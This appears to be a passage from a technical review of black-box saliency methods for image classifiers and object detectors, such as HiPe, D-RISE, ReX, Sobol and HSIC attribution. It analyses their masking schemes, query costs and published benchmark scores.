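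### Overlapping blocks and a relative threshold

HiPe goes through these steps:

1. Lay a grid of d by d cells over the image, where d is the base-2 logarithm of the shorter side, rounded up. For a 224-by-224 image, the logarithm is 7.8, so d is 8 and each cell is 28 pixels wide.
2. List every block of two by two cells. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half, so a feature on the border between two cells still falls inside some block.
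3. Keep a block only if the saliency map s, which starts at zero everywhere, reaches the middle of its range somewhere inside it: max s(block) ≥ min s + (max s − min s) / 2
4. For each block that passes, replace its pixels with their mean to get a masked image x′, and query the model. Add any drop in confidence to every pixel of the block: s ← s + max(0, f(x) − f(x′)) · m, where m is 1 inside the block and 0 outside.
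5. Double d and go back to step 2. Stop when d exceeds a quarter of the shorter side, or when no block passes.

(The published formula in step 4 has |m − 1| instead of m. With masks defined as above, that would credit everything except the hidden block.)

HiPe can process all the blocks at one grid size together, so a 224-by-224 image takes three rounds. The threshold depends on each map's own range, which avoids the problem IASSA had with a fixed value of 0.3. It is also strict, as Cooper and colleagues intended, because one very important region raises the threshold for all the others. On artificial images with one bright spot, a mid-range threshold gave maps comparable to those from a threshold at the mean, with fewer masks. But the "model" in that test only added up the pixel values, so no region's effect depended on any other, which is the easiest case for HiPe.

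Because the blocks overlap, an interior cell lies under four of them, but a corner cell lies under only one. If a small interior feature and a small corner feature lower the score equally when masked, the interior one receives four times as much saliency. The corner feature's saliency then falls below the mid-range, so HiPe drops it after the first round. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of blocks that covered it would prevent this.

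### How much the pruning saves

A grid of d by d cells contains (d − 1)² blocks. Without the threshold, grids of 8, 16 and 32 cells a side need 49, 225 and 961 queries, for a total of 1,235, plus one for the intact image. HiPe stops there because the next grid would have 64 cells a side, which is more than a quarter of 224. Its smallest blocks are 14 pixels wide, although Cooper and colleagues give the minimum as 4.

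To see what the threshold saves, suppose the classifier relies on one square object, aligned with the grid and well away from the border, and the classifier's score falls in proportion to how much of the object is hidden. If the object exactly fills one of the 64 starting cells, four blocks cover it, and each causes the full drop in score. After the first round, the object's cell has a saliency of 4, the cells beside it have 2 and the diagonal ones have 1. The mid-range is 2, so the object's cell and the four beside it pass, forming a cross that 33 blocks of the next grid touch. After the second round, only the object passes, and 25 blocks of the finest grid touch it.

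| Grid | Width of hidden block | No pruning | Object 28 pixels wide | Object 112 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 56 pixels | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 16 × 16 | 28 pixels | 225 | 33 | 81 |
| 32 × 32 | 14 pixels | 961 | 25 | 289 |
| Total | | 1,235 | 107 | 419 |

Pruning cuts the number of queries by more than nine tenths for the small object, but only by two thirds for an object that fills a quarter of the frame.

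### Faster than RISE, with mixed scores

Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe with ResNet50 on COCO and PASCAL VOC 2007.

| | COCO, HiPe | COCO, RISE | VOC, HiPe | VOC, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per map | 0.94 | 25.87 | 0.95 | 23.61 |
| Pointing game (%) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

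HiPe was about 25 times as fast as RISE, but only part of that speedup comes from adapting the masks. If RISE used its customary 8,000 masks and a query took equally long in both methods, HiPe's 0.94 seconds corresponds to roughly 290 queries, which fits the range in the worked example. Without pruning, HiPe would need 1,235 queries, so the small fixed grid would account for a factor of about six and the pruning for a factor of about four. Cooper and colleagues didn't measure how much quality RISE would lose with fewer masks.

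The HiPe paper copied RISE's pointing scores from the 2018 RISE paper instead of running the benchmark. RISE scored 54.7% on COCO in Fong and colleagues' re-implementation, which would leave HiPe only 0.1 points behind. The 3.3-point gap on VOC is harder to dismiss.

On COCO, HiPe had the best insertion score of the nine methods, but only two had a worse deletion score. Both scores come from 1,000 random samples. The difference may be because HiPe stops refining most of the image early, so large areas share the same value and the deletion test removes their pixels in arbitrary order. The replacement colour may matter too. HiPe fills each block with its mean colour, which is closer to the blurred image that insertion starts from than to the zeros that deletion uses.

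### Two objects that can replace each other

HiPe hides one region at a time. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't detect when hiding two distant regions together, such as a microwave and an oven, changes the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects.

If a photograph has a sheep at each end, a classifier might give "sheep" a score of 0.9 as long as either animal is visible. No block covers both sheep, so all 49 first-round queries return 0.9 and the map stays at zero. The mid-range is therefore also zero, so every block passes. HiPe then runs all 1,235 queries and returns a blank map.

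A blank map shows that something went wrong, but HiPe can also produce a wrong map that looks ordinary. Suppose the score is 0.8 if either sheep is visible, plus 0.1 if a fence is visible. Hiding the fence lowers the score by 0.1, while hiding one sheep changes nothing, so HiPe ranks the fence highest and drops both sheep after the first round. With each region visible half the time, RISE would give each sheep 0.85, the fence 0.70 and an irrelevant region 0.65, which is the right order.

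Like sliding-window occlusion, HiPe has no such trouble with a classifier that needs both sheep.

### Object detectors: D-RISE and BODEM

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position and a class, so there is no single class score to average. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this by measuring how well the detector still finds the target box when part of the image is hidden. Their method, D-RISE, compares the target t with every box j that the detector proposes for the masked image:

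similarity(t, j) = IoU(t, j) · cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) · Oⱼ

IoU is the overlap of the two boxes, P is a box's list of class probabilities, and O is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. The product is low if any factor is low. The highest similarity among all the boxes becomes the mask's score, and RISE then sums the masks, weighted by their scores, to produce the saliency map.

D-RISE draws its masks from a fixed distribution, typically 5,000 masks on a 16-by-16 grid. This took about 70 seconds per image with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 with the Faster R-CNN detector. But the masks don't depend on the target, so the same 5,000 queries produce a map for every box in the image.

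One of their experiments comes close to providing a ground truth for the saliency map. They trained YOLOv3 on pictures in which a blue dot marked the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they moved the dot to an empty part of a picture, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

*Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence for object detection in image data* (Moradi, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended coarse-to-fine masking to object detectors with a method called BODEM. BODEM uses six levels of masks, with blocks 128 pixels wide at the first level and 4 at the last. For each mask, it picks a seed block at random, favouring blocks that scored high at the previous level, and hides it along with half of its neighbours. At the first level, it hides 4 of the 8 adjacent blocks, and at the second, 12 of the 24 blocks within two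 blocks of the seed.

BODEM uses only the positions of the boxes, because some of the tested detectors output nothing else. A mask's score is 1 − IoU between the original box and the nearest box the detector outputs after masking. Each block's new saliency is 0.3 times its old saliency plus 0.7 times the average score of the masks that hid it. If that average is zero, the block instead keeps a fifth of its old saliency. A block whose saliency is zero stays at zero.

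BODEM's pruning rule is much gentler than HiPe's mid-range rule. It drops a block only if none of the masks hiding it moved the box at all, so it rarely loses a weak region but may prune very little. Moradi and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation but report neither query counts nor running times. The masks follow the saliency of one object, so an image with ten objects needs ten searches, whereas D-RISE can use one set of masks for all of them.

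The comparison used screenshots of software, aerial photographs of aeroplanes and pictures of vehicles, with a different detector for each type of image. Each table cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

| Images | D-RISE | LIME | BODEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, YOLOv5 | 0.113 / 0.612 | 0.089 / 0.737 | 0.058 / 0.875 |
| Aeroplanes, R-CNN | 0.128 / 0.597 | 0.093 / 0.712 | 0.064 / 0.856 |
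| Vehicles, SSD | 0.137 / 0.605 | 0.102 / 0.728 | 0.069 / 0.860 |

BODEM's lead is large and consistent, although the aeroplane test set had only 83 images. However, both test scores track the overlap of boxes, which BODEM also measures while it builds its map. If hiding a cat's face left the box in place but changed the label to "dog", D-RISE would count the face as important, BODEM would not, and the test would score BODEM's map higher. Moradi and colleagues credit the hierarchical masks for the improvement, but they don't report running D-RISE's random masks with BODEM's box-only score, which would have tested that claim.

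Redundant objects are less of a problem in object detection than in classification, because the target is one particular box and a second sheep elsewhere in the image can't replace the one inside it. However, two parts of the same animal can still be redundant if the detector needs only one of them. BODEM reveals their importance only if they are close enough together for one mask to hide both.

Starting with large blocks also helps with object detectors, because small masks can fail to explain large objects. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) compared several kinds of mask on industrial images. A sliding window 32 pixels wide gave no explanation for some large objects, and a 64-pixel window still failed on a few. The sliding window had the best scores on most measures, but only because those scores left out the failures.

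D-RISE and BODEM remain reference points. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, discusses both in detail and describes research on explaining detectors as still scarce compared with work on classifiers.

### Trying every combination of four regions

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, had a better answer to redundancy. They took it from the theory of actual causality, which asks whether something would have made a difference under some change of circumstances. A region counts as a cause of the label if there is a set of other regions, called a witness, that meets two conditions. Hiding the witness, or any part of it, leaves the label unchanged, but hiding the witness and the region together changes it. The region's responsibility is

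r = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the size of the smallest witness. In the photograph with two sheep, each sheep is a witness for the other, so k is 1 and both get a responsibility of ½. An irrelevant region gets zero.

Checking every set of pixels is impossible, so Chockler and colleagues cut the image into four rectangles at random and test every combination of visible and hidden rectangles. There are 16 combinations, which require 14 new queries, excluding the intact and fully hidden images. They cut each rectangle that has some responsibility into four again and repeat the process. They restart the whole procedure from another random cut, 50 times in the 2021 experiments, and average the results to produce the final map.

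The restarts matter because a single cut can be misleading. If the decisive object is in the middle of the image, all four quarters may look equally important, and the search stops without locating it. Each restart also begins with the whole image, so discarded regions can be reconsidered, whereas HiPe never returns to a region it has dropped.

Chockler and colleagues covered parts of ImageNet photographs with patches. More than 60% of their method's explanations did not overlap the patch, almost 20 percentage points more than for RISE, the next best method. On another set of images, where a pasted red panda was the known reason for the label, their method found the panda in 72.3% of cases and RISE in 55.8%. DeepCover, an earlier tool that ranks pixels using statistics from software debugging, did better than both, at 76.7%.

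### ReX and sufficient sets of pixels

The method grew into a tool called ReX. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024; final version June 2026) defines an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the original label when everything else is hidden. A region's responsibility is now one divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it.

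| Classifier needs | Responsibility of A and B, 2021 | Responsibility of A and B, ReX | Irrelevant region, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | ½ each | 1 each | 0 |
| A and B | 1 each | ½ each | 0 |

Both definitions separate the relevant regions from the irrelevant one in both cases, which neither HiPe nor sliding-window occlusion can do. (The algorithm printed in the 2026 version still has the 2021 formula, while its worked example follows the new definition.)

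Subdividing takes more care when the label depends on two regions together, because hiding one while splitting the other would change the label no matter how the other was split. ReX keeps the first region visible while it splits the second, then reverses their roles.

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of queries is at most proportional to 2ˢnN, for s regions per cut, n pixels and N restarts. With ReX's default of 20 restarts, that product is about 16 million for a 224-by-224 image. Actual counts should be far lower. If one quarter is enough at every level and all cuts are even, regions fall below the stopping size of 10 pixels after seven levels, and 20 restarts take about 2,000 queries. The restarts are independent, so these queries need only about seven rounds.

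By default, ReX saves computation partly by refining only the smallest combination of regions that keeps the label. In an image of two sheep, each restart therefore focuses on one sheep, and the map shows both only if different ways of dividing the image favour different sheep. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the map had two peaks, one on each side of the person. By 100 restarts, the peak at the rear tyre dominated, but the other remained.

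The pruning also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important regions. Chockler and colleagues say this can fail in principle, especially for images designed to fool a classifier, but that they haven't seen this happen in practice.

ReX was compared with other methods on four image collections and three networks. The ImageNet results include the share of the image each method needs to restore the label when pixels are added in the order ranked by its saliency map. The other scores are divided by the network's confidence on the intact image, so insertion scores can exceed 1.

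| Network | Method | Share of image needed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 | RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| ViT | ReX | 16.9% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| ViT | LIME | 22.5% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| ViT | RISE | 33.6% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt | ReX | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| ConvNeXt | LIME | 4.9% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
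| ConvNeXt | RISE | 6.2% | 0.81 | 0.51 |

ReX beat RISE in every comparison except deletion on ViT, a vision transformer. ReX took about 4 seconds per map, or 6 including the time to extract the pixel set, while RISE took about 10. LIME took about as long as ReX and had better insertion scores on ViT for all four image collections. LIME also had better insertion scores on ConvNeXt for the photographs with added patches. ResNet50 was the only model on which ReX had the best insertion scores for every collection.

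The small pixel sets are weaker evidence in ReX's favour than they look, because it is the only method compared here that searches for sufficient sets. It is also unclear how much the sets reveal about the classifier. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025), which uses ReX to compare classifiers, acknowledges that virtually every masked image ReX creates lies outside the distribution of ordinary images. If 3% of a photograph on a black background still gets the label "bus", those pixels are enough for the classifier, but it may have relied on others in the full photograph.

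Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of quality. In a picture of a starfish with four separate sufficient sets, ReX's map had an insertion score of 0.97 but a poor deletion score of 0.32, because the classifier keeps the label until all four sets are gone. They argue that a map with scattered high values can score well on deletion because removing those pixels breaks up all the evidence at once. Their results on ImageNet with ResNet50 support this. GradientShap, a gradient-based method with diffuse maps, had the best deletion score (0.10) but needed 29% of the image to restore the label. The argument is weaker when two equally compact maps of the same image differ in deletion score, because a map that ranks all four sets near the top should score better and deserves to.

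Researchers have since extended ReX to medical images. *3D ReX* (2025) applies it to three-dimensional brain scans. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX's pixel sets to create altered images, and reports that no image in its datasets had several separate explanations. Such redundancy may therefore matter less in these images than in photographs of sheep.

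*You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) uses one search to explain all the objects found by a detector, instead of a separate search for each. Each masked image reveals the same part of every object's bounding box, such as the upper left quarter. As soon as some combination of parts restores an object's label, the search discards the rest of that box. With YOLO, this took 271 queries for ten objects and 321 for twenty, compared with 2,071 and 3,864 when ReX was applied to each object in turn. The saving was smaller with Faster R-CNN, which needed 170 queries instead of 530 for ten objects.

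The drawback is that the method returns the first sufficient part it finds, even if a smaller or more natural one exists. In one picture, the explanation for "person" was a foot, although the whole body was visible. Kelly and colleagues did not compare their tool with D-RISE and wrote that no black-box tool for detectors existed.

Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, explain detections in video by reusing the saliency map from one frame for the next instead of starting a new search. Their method was about a hundred times as fast as D-RISE, with comparable scores, but it assumes that objects are rigid and don't rotate.

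## Fixed mask designs that need fewer queries

HiPe explains an image in about 300 queries, while RISE usually takes 8,000. However, several later methods choose all their masks in advance, as RISE does, and either use fewer queries than RISE or get somewhat better maps from the same number. An adaptive method should be compared with these too before its results are credited to the adaptation.

### Sobol attribution

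Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, borrowed a tool that engineers use to find which inputs drive the output of a simulation. Their method dims random combinations of regions, records how much the class score varies, and works out how much of that variance involves each region. The total Sobol index of region i is

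Tᵢ = E[ Var( f | all regions except i ) ] / Var( f )

The numerator is the variance that region i causes when every other region is held fixed, averaged over the possible settings of those other regions. A simpler first-order index, Var( E[ f | region i ] ) / Var( f ), measures only the region's effect on its own, without its interactions with other regions.

The toy model returns 1 if region A or region B is visible. If each region is shown independently half the time, the score is 1 in three cases out of four, so its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. When B is visible, A makes no difference, so the variance due to A is 0. When B is hidden, the score is 1 or 0 depending on A, so the variance is 1/4. The average of the two is 1/8, and dividing by 3/16 gives A a total index of 2/3. B also gets 2/3, and an irrelevant region gets zero. The first-order indices of A and B are only 1/3 each. The remaining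 third of the variance comes from their interaction, which is counted in both total indices.

To estimate the index on a real model, Fel and colleagues compare pairs of masks that differ in a single cell:

1. Draw N masks U₁ to U_N and a second set of N masks. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to dim it.
2. For each cell i, copy the first set but take the value of cell i from the second set. Call these copies Uⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾.
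3. Query the model on all the masks. With V as the variance of the scores on the first set, compute Tᵢ ≈ Σ ( f(Uⱼ) − f(Uⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) )² / (2NV).

Fel and colleagues take their masks from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills the space of possible masks more evenly than random draws do. With d grid cells, their method needs N(d + 2) queries. They used N = 32 and an 11-by-11 grid (d = 121), which gives 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries.

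On 2,000 ImageNet images, Sobol attribution had a lower (better) deletion score than RISE with 8,000 masks on all four networks tested, including ResNet50V2 (0.121 against 0.127) and VGG16 (0.109 against 0.121). It also scored 0.8 to 3.8 points higher in all four pointing-game comparisons. Interactions clearly mattered, since the first-order index, which ignores them, had a worse deletion score of 0.170 on ResNet50V2. Halving the number of queries to 1,968 barely changed the total index's score (0.123), while 984 queries gave 0.140. The results lack a comparison with RISE at 4,000 or 2,000 masks.

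Each pair of masks tests only one cell, which is a weakness when the model's output rarely changes. In the earlier example, the model returns 1 only if five particular cells are all visible. Changing one of them matters only if the other four are visible, so with random on-off masks only one pair in 32 shows a difference. With 32 pairs per cell, a relevant cell has a 36% chance of scoring exactly zero. RISE with 4,000 masks would largely avoid this problem because every mask contributes to every cell's score.

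The index also has no sign, so if showing the white sheep lowers the score for "cow", they still count as important for it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that hides each cell alone and checks whether the score falls. It helped in most of the pointing-game tests but worsened the deletion score on every network (0.145 on ResNet50V2). It also has the same problem as sliding-window occlusion. In the toy model, hiding A alone changes nothing, so the sign of A's index is undefined or determined by noise.

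### HSIC uses every mask for every region

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, asked a different statistical question: does the model's output depend on whether a region is visible? Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. Take two random masks, let m and m′ be the visibility of one region in each, and let y and y′ be the model's scores. A function k measures how similar m and m′ are, and l does the same for y and y′. Then

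HSIC = E[ k(m, m′) · l(y, y′) ] + E[ k(m, m′) ] · E[ l(y, y′) ] − 2 E[ E′[ k(m, m′) ] · E′[ l(y, y′) ] ]

where E′ averages over the second mask only. In practice k is 1 if the two masks agree on the region and 0 otherwise, and l falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the scores move apart. From p masks, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ tr( K H L H ) / (p − 1)²

K and L are tables of the values of k and l for every pair of masks, H is a matrix that subtracts the row and column means, and tr adds up the diagonal.

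The definition becomes much simpler when each region is visible half the time. The average of k over the second mask is then always 1/2, the last two terms combine to −½ E[ l ], and what remains is

HSIC = ¼ · ( average l when the masks agree on the region − average l when they disagree )

A region matters if masks that treat it alike tend to get similar scores. In the toy model, let l be 1 for equal scores and 0 for different ones. Two masks that both show A always get equal scores, and two that both hide A get equal scores half the time, so l averages 0.75 when the masks agree on A. If only one mask shows A, that mask scores 1 and the other scores 1 half the time, so l averages 0.5. HSIC is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / 4 = 1/16. For an irrelevant region, the average is the same whether or not the masks agree, so HSIC is zero.

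| The model returns 1 if | First-order Sobol index of A | Total Sobol index of A | HSIC of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is visible | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/16 |
| A and B are both visible | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/16 |
| exactly one of them is visible | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that HSIC for a single region can be zero even though the region matters through an interaction. Novello and colleagues illustrate this with a similar example and add a second index for pairs of regions, which needs no extra queries. In a photograph of a puma, the pair formed by the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the best single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. The researchers chose such pictures by hand and say that not every image has strong interactions.

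When the output has only two values, as here, HSIC equals a quarter of the squared difference between the average score with the region visible and the average with it hidden. The unsquared difference is the correction Hatakeyama and colleagues made to RISE, so part of HSIC's efficiency may come from subtracting averages. When scores vary continuously, HSIC can also detect other effects, such as a region that changes the spread of the scores but not their mean. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for every masked image. RISE should then give every pixel 0.9, but it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. With 764 on-off masks, chance differences in that number produce a standard error of about 0.03, and the map shows a pattern although no pixel matters. HSIC gives zero everywhere. Dividing by the actual number would fix RISE without extra queries.

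Novello and colleagues used a 7-by-7 grid with either 764 or 1,536 masks and tested 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the results for 1,536 masks. The results for 764 masks were at most 0.011 worse.

| Network | Deletion: RISE | Sobol | HSIC | Insertion: RISE | Sobol | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.105 | 0.554 | 0.370 | 0.481 |
| VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.485 | 0.313 | 0.395 |
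| EfficientNet | 0.113 | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.439 | 0.309 | 0.366 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.331 | 0.392 |

HSIC has the best deletion scores and RISE the best insertion scores, by wide margins. Sobol attribution looks much weaker than it did in 2021. It scores worse than RISE in deletion on two networks and far worse in insertion, which Fel and colleagues had reported only in their supplement. The deletion comparison may be unreliable. All four Sobol deletion scores match the 2021 figures to the third decimal despite a different number of images, so they were probably copied.

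Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours sharp maps like those from their HSIC method, while insertion favours spread-out maps like RISE's. Their object detection test doesn't fit this well. With the YOLOv4 detector and 1,000 COCO images, HSIC had a better insertion score than D-RISE (0.658 against 0.634) and a worse deletion score (0.088 against 0.074). HSIC used 764 masks per image to D-RISE's 5,000, so even equal scores would be a good result for HSIC.

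### Voronoi-RISE changes the shape of the masks

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) keeps RISE's averaging but replaces its square cells with irregular polygons from a Voronoi mesh. To build a mesh, the method scatters points at random over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point. Voronoi-RISE then hides a random selection of the polygons and blurs the edges. It switches between many meshes, 1,000 in the main test, so that no single mesh's borders show up in the saliency map.

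The second change rules out masks that hide everything or nothing, since neither says anything about where the evidence is. With n cells, each visible with probability p, the chance of such a mask is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

This probability is 39% for 9 cells and p = 0.1, so the guarantee saves many queries. With RISE's usual 49 cells and p = 0.5, it is less than four in a quadrillion, so the guarantee saves almost no queries.

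Sakowicz compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using 8,000 masks for each method on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16. On ResNet50, Voronoi masks improved deletion from 0.099 to 0.092 and insertion from 0.658 to 0.666, but lowered pointing accuracy from 87.3% to 86.0%. The pattern was the same on VGG16.

A smaller test is more useful for judging adaptive methods because it shows how RISE performs with fewer masks. The figures below are averages over 142 single-object photographs, classified by ResNet50, and over eight combinations of grid size and visibility.

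| Masks | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: Voronoi-RISE | Insertion: RISE | Insertion: Voronoi-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.616 | 0.619 |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.651 | 0.659 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.661 | 0.668 |
| 4,000 | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.670 | 0.678 |

Voronoi-RISE with 1,000 masks performs about as well as RISE with 4,000. But plain RISE also loses less than 0.01 on either score when it uses a quarter as many masks, so an adaptive method that matches RISE with a quarter of the queries may be little improvement. The loss could be larger at RISE's standard setting, because some of the grids in this test were coarser than its usual one, and coarse maps converge with fewer masks.

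Sakowicz also found that blur strength affected quality far more than the Voronoi shapes did. RISE ties its blur to cell size, so users can't adjust the two separately.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. RISE's insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.727 in the original paper, 0.658 in Sakowicz's reproduction and 0.554 in tests by Novello and colleagues. Sakowicz looked for the cause of the gap between the first two scores but couldn't find it.

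### Superpixels at several scales

MFPP (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid) divides the image into superpixels at several scales, from coarse to fine, and draws random masks at each scale, so the user doesn't have to guess the size of the important features. In *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to object detectors under the name D-CLOSE. They used 800 masks at each of five scales, from 150 to 2,400 superpixels, for a total of 4,000 queries, compared with 5,000 for D-RISE. They report better scores and shorter running times than D-RISE for the YOLOX detector on COCO.

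The superpixels may not be the reason. As in RISE, the method enlarges each mask and cuts out a window at a random offset, but the published setting enlarges the mask 3.2 times in each direction. If this setting is taken literally, the window covers about a tenth of the enlarged mask and can come from anywhere in it. The superpixel borders then no longer follow the contours in the photograph, and the masks are irregular patches of different sizes, much like Voronoi cells.

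At each scale, D-CLOSE divides each pixel's total by how often the masks showed it, a correction that RISE lacks and that needs no extra queries. It then combines the five maps by repeated addition and multiplication. In an ablation, the combination step raised the share of saliency inside the object's box from 13% to 35%, but raised the difference between insertion and deletion only from 87.4 to 88.1. Multiplication explains much of this, because squaring a map concentrates it around its peaks without changing the order of the pixels, and insertion and deletion depend only on that order.

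### HSIC as a baseline in 2026

Gu and colleagues included RISE and HSIC in their 2026 tests of TRACE. On correctly classified ImageNet images with ResNet-101, RISE scored 0.622 in insertion and 0.248 in deletion, and HSIC scored 0.625 and 0.227. With the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, RISE did slightly better on both scores. RISE also did better on both scores for the paper's two other image sets, with either network. HSIC's 2022 lead in deletion thus appeared in only one of the six comparisons.

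Both did far worse than a greedy search that adds one region at a time, which scored 0.841 and 0.130 on the same ResNet-101 pictures with about 4,100 queries per image. The search picks each region for how much it raises the score, which is nearly what insertion measures, so some of that lead comes from the choice of metric. These results don't include Sobol attribution.

### Why choose the masks in advance

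A fixed design estimates a quantity defined before sampling. For example, every HSIC run on a 7-by-7 grid with half the cells visible estimates the same quantity, and more masks bring the estimate closer to it. It is therefore reasonable to compare maps of two images or two classifiers. With an adaptive sampler that simply averages scores, part of the difference between two maps may come from the masks.

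With fixed masks, all the queries fit in one round, so a graphics card that takes 256 images at a time can process 764 masks in three batches. The same outputs also yield a map for every class the classifier can predict, as Sakowicz points out for RISE, whereas a search that follows the evidence for "cow" has to start again for "sheep". Masks that don't depend on the image can be reused across a whole dataset, but if they happen to favour one corner, every map will have the same error. Sharing masks helps when comparing two classifiers on the same image, because some of the error cancels.

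Fixed masks also can't miss a region the way HiPe missed the two sheep, because a misleading early output is only one term in an average.

Fixed designs use as many queries on the background as on the object, which adds up to a large number at fine resolution. HiPe's smallest blocks are 14 pixels wide, and it needs roughly 290 queries. Sobol attribution with cells of that size would need a 16-by-16 grid and 8,256 queries. HSIC has no formula that ties its number of queries to the number of cells, but Novello and colleagues tested it on classifiers only with the 7-by-7 grid, where each cell is 32 pixels wide. Adaptive sampling is most likely to have a real advantage when the map needs fine detail or the model rarely responds to random masks.

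## Searching for a small set of decisive regions

RISE and HSIC score each region by its average effect over many masks, so the scores may not show which regions the classifier needs together. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and a classifier outputs "dog" only if the head and body of the same dog are visible. All four regions have the same average effect, so the two highest-scoring regions could be one dog's head and the other dog's body, which would not produce the label if shown alone.

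Search methods look directly for either a small set of regions that is enough for the prediction, or an order for revealing regions that makes the prediction return as early as possible. ReX finds small sets by subdividing rectangles. Some other methods first cut the image into about 50 superpixels, then search for the best ones to show.

### Adding one region at a time

Greedy selection tries each region alone and keeps the best. It then tries every remaining region together with that one, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked all the regions. Each step depends on the results of all earlier steps.

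Most of these searches use a two-sided score. If G(S) is the model's output when only the regions in S are visible, and V is the set of all regions, the score is

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V \ S)

The first term measures whether S is sufficient, and the other two measure how much the output falls when S is hidden. In the toy model that needs A or B, region A scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the model needs both A and B, region A scores 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. An irrelevant region scores 0 in both cases, so greedy search starts correctly either way. It fails on the picture of two dogs, because no single region is sufficient and the output doesn't fall when any one of them is hidden. Every region therefore scores 0, and the first choice is arbitrary.

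Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, applied greedy selection to saliency maps with an objective that adds up four scores:

- Consistency is how well the network's features for the visible regions match the target class.
- Collaboration is how poorly the features match once those regions are hidden.
- Confidence is how certain the network is about the masked image.
- Effectiveness is how much the selected regions differ from one another, which discourages redundant choices.

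CLIP's features are its normal output, but an ordinary classifier's features are activations from just before the final layer, so computing the full objective for a classifier requires more than black-box access.

The 2024 method also relied on another method's saliency map to form its regions. It ranked small patches by that map and grouped patches of similar rank, so an error in the map could put important and irrelevant patches in the same region. In a follow-up also called *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced these groups with superpixels and named the new method LIMA. They weighted the four scores 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01, values they chose from experience. On ImageNet with CLIP ViT-L, insertion improved from 0.675 to 0.744 and deletion from 0.135 to 0.093.

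### Why the guarantee from 2024 does not hold

The 2024 paper claimed that its objective was submodular, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already visible. If adding a region also never lowers the value of a submodular function, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible for a set of that size.

Image classifiers aren't submodular. If a model needs to see both regions A and B, revealing A helps only when B is already visible. The later version of LIMA drops this assumption and justifies the search by its results.

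Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, proved that the two-sided score can't be submodular in any interesting case. Adding the formula for a set to the formula for its complement gives

F(S) + F(V \ S) = 2G(V)

Submodularity requires F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) for any two sets A and B. The same inequality must hold for the complements of these sets, and replacing the F of each complement with 2G(V) minus the F of the original set reverses it, so the two sides must always be equal. Each region would then contribute a fixed amount regardless of which other regions are visible, and testing each region once on its own would give the best order.

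### Counting the queries for 50 regions

With 50 regions, greedy search compares 50 candidates in the first step, 49 in the second, and so on, for a total of 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275. The two-sided score takes two queries per candidate, so ordering all 50 regions takes 2,550 queries. In general, ordering n regions takes n(n + 1) queries, so 100 regions take 10,100. The queries within a step can run in parallel, but each step depends on the results of the previous one, so 50 regions take 50 rounds.

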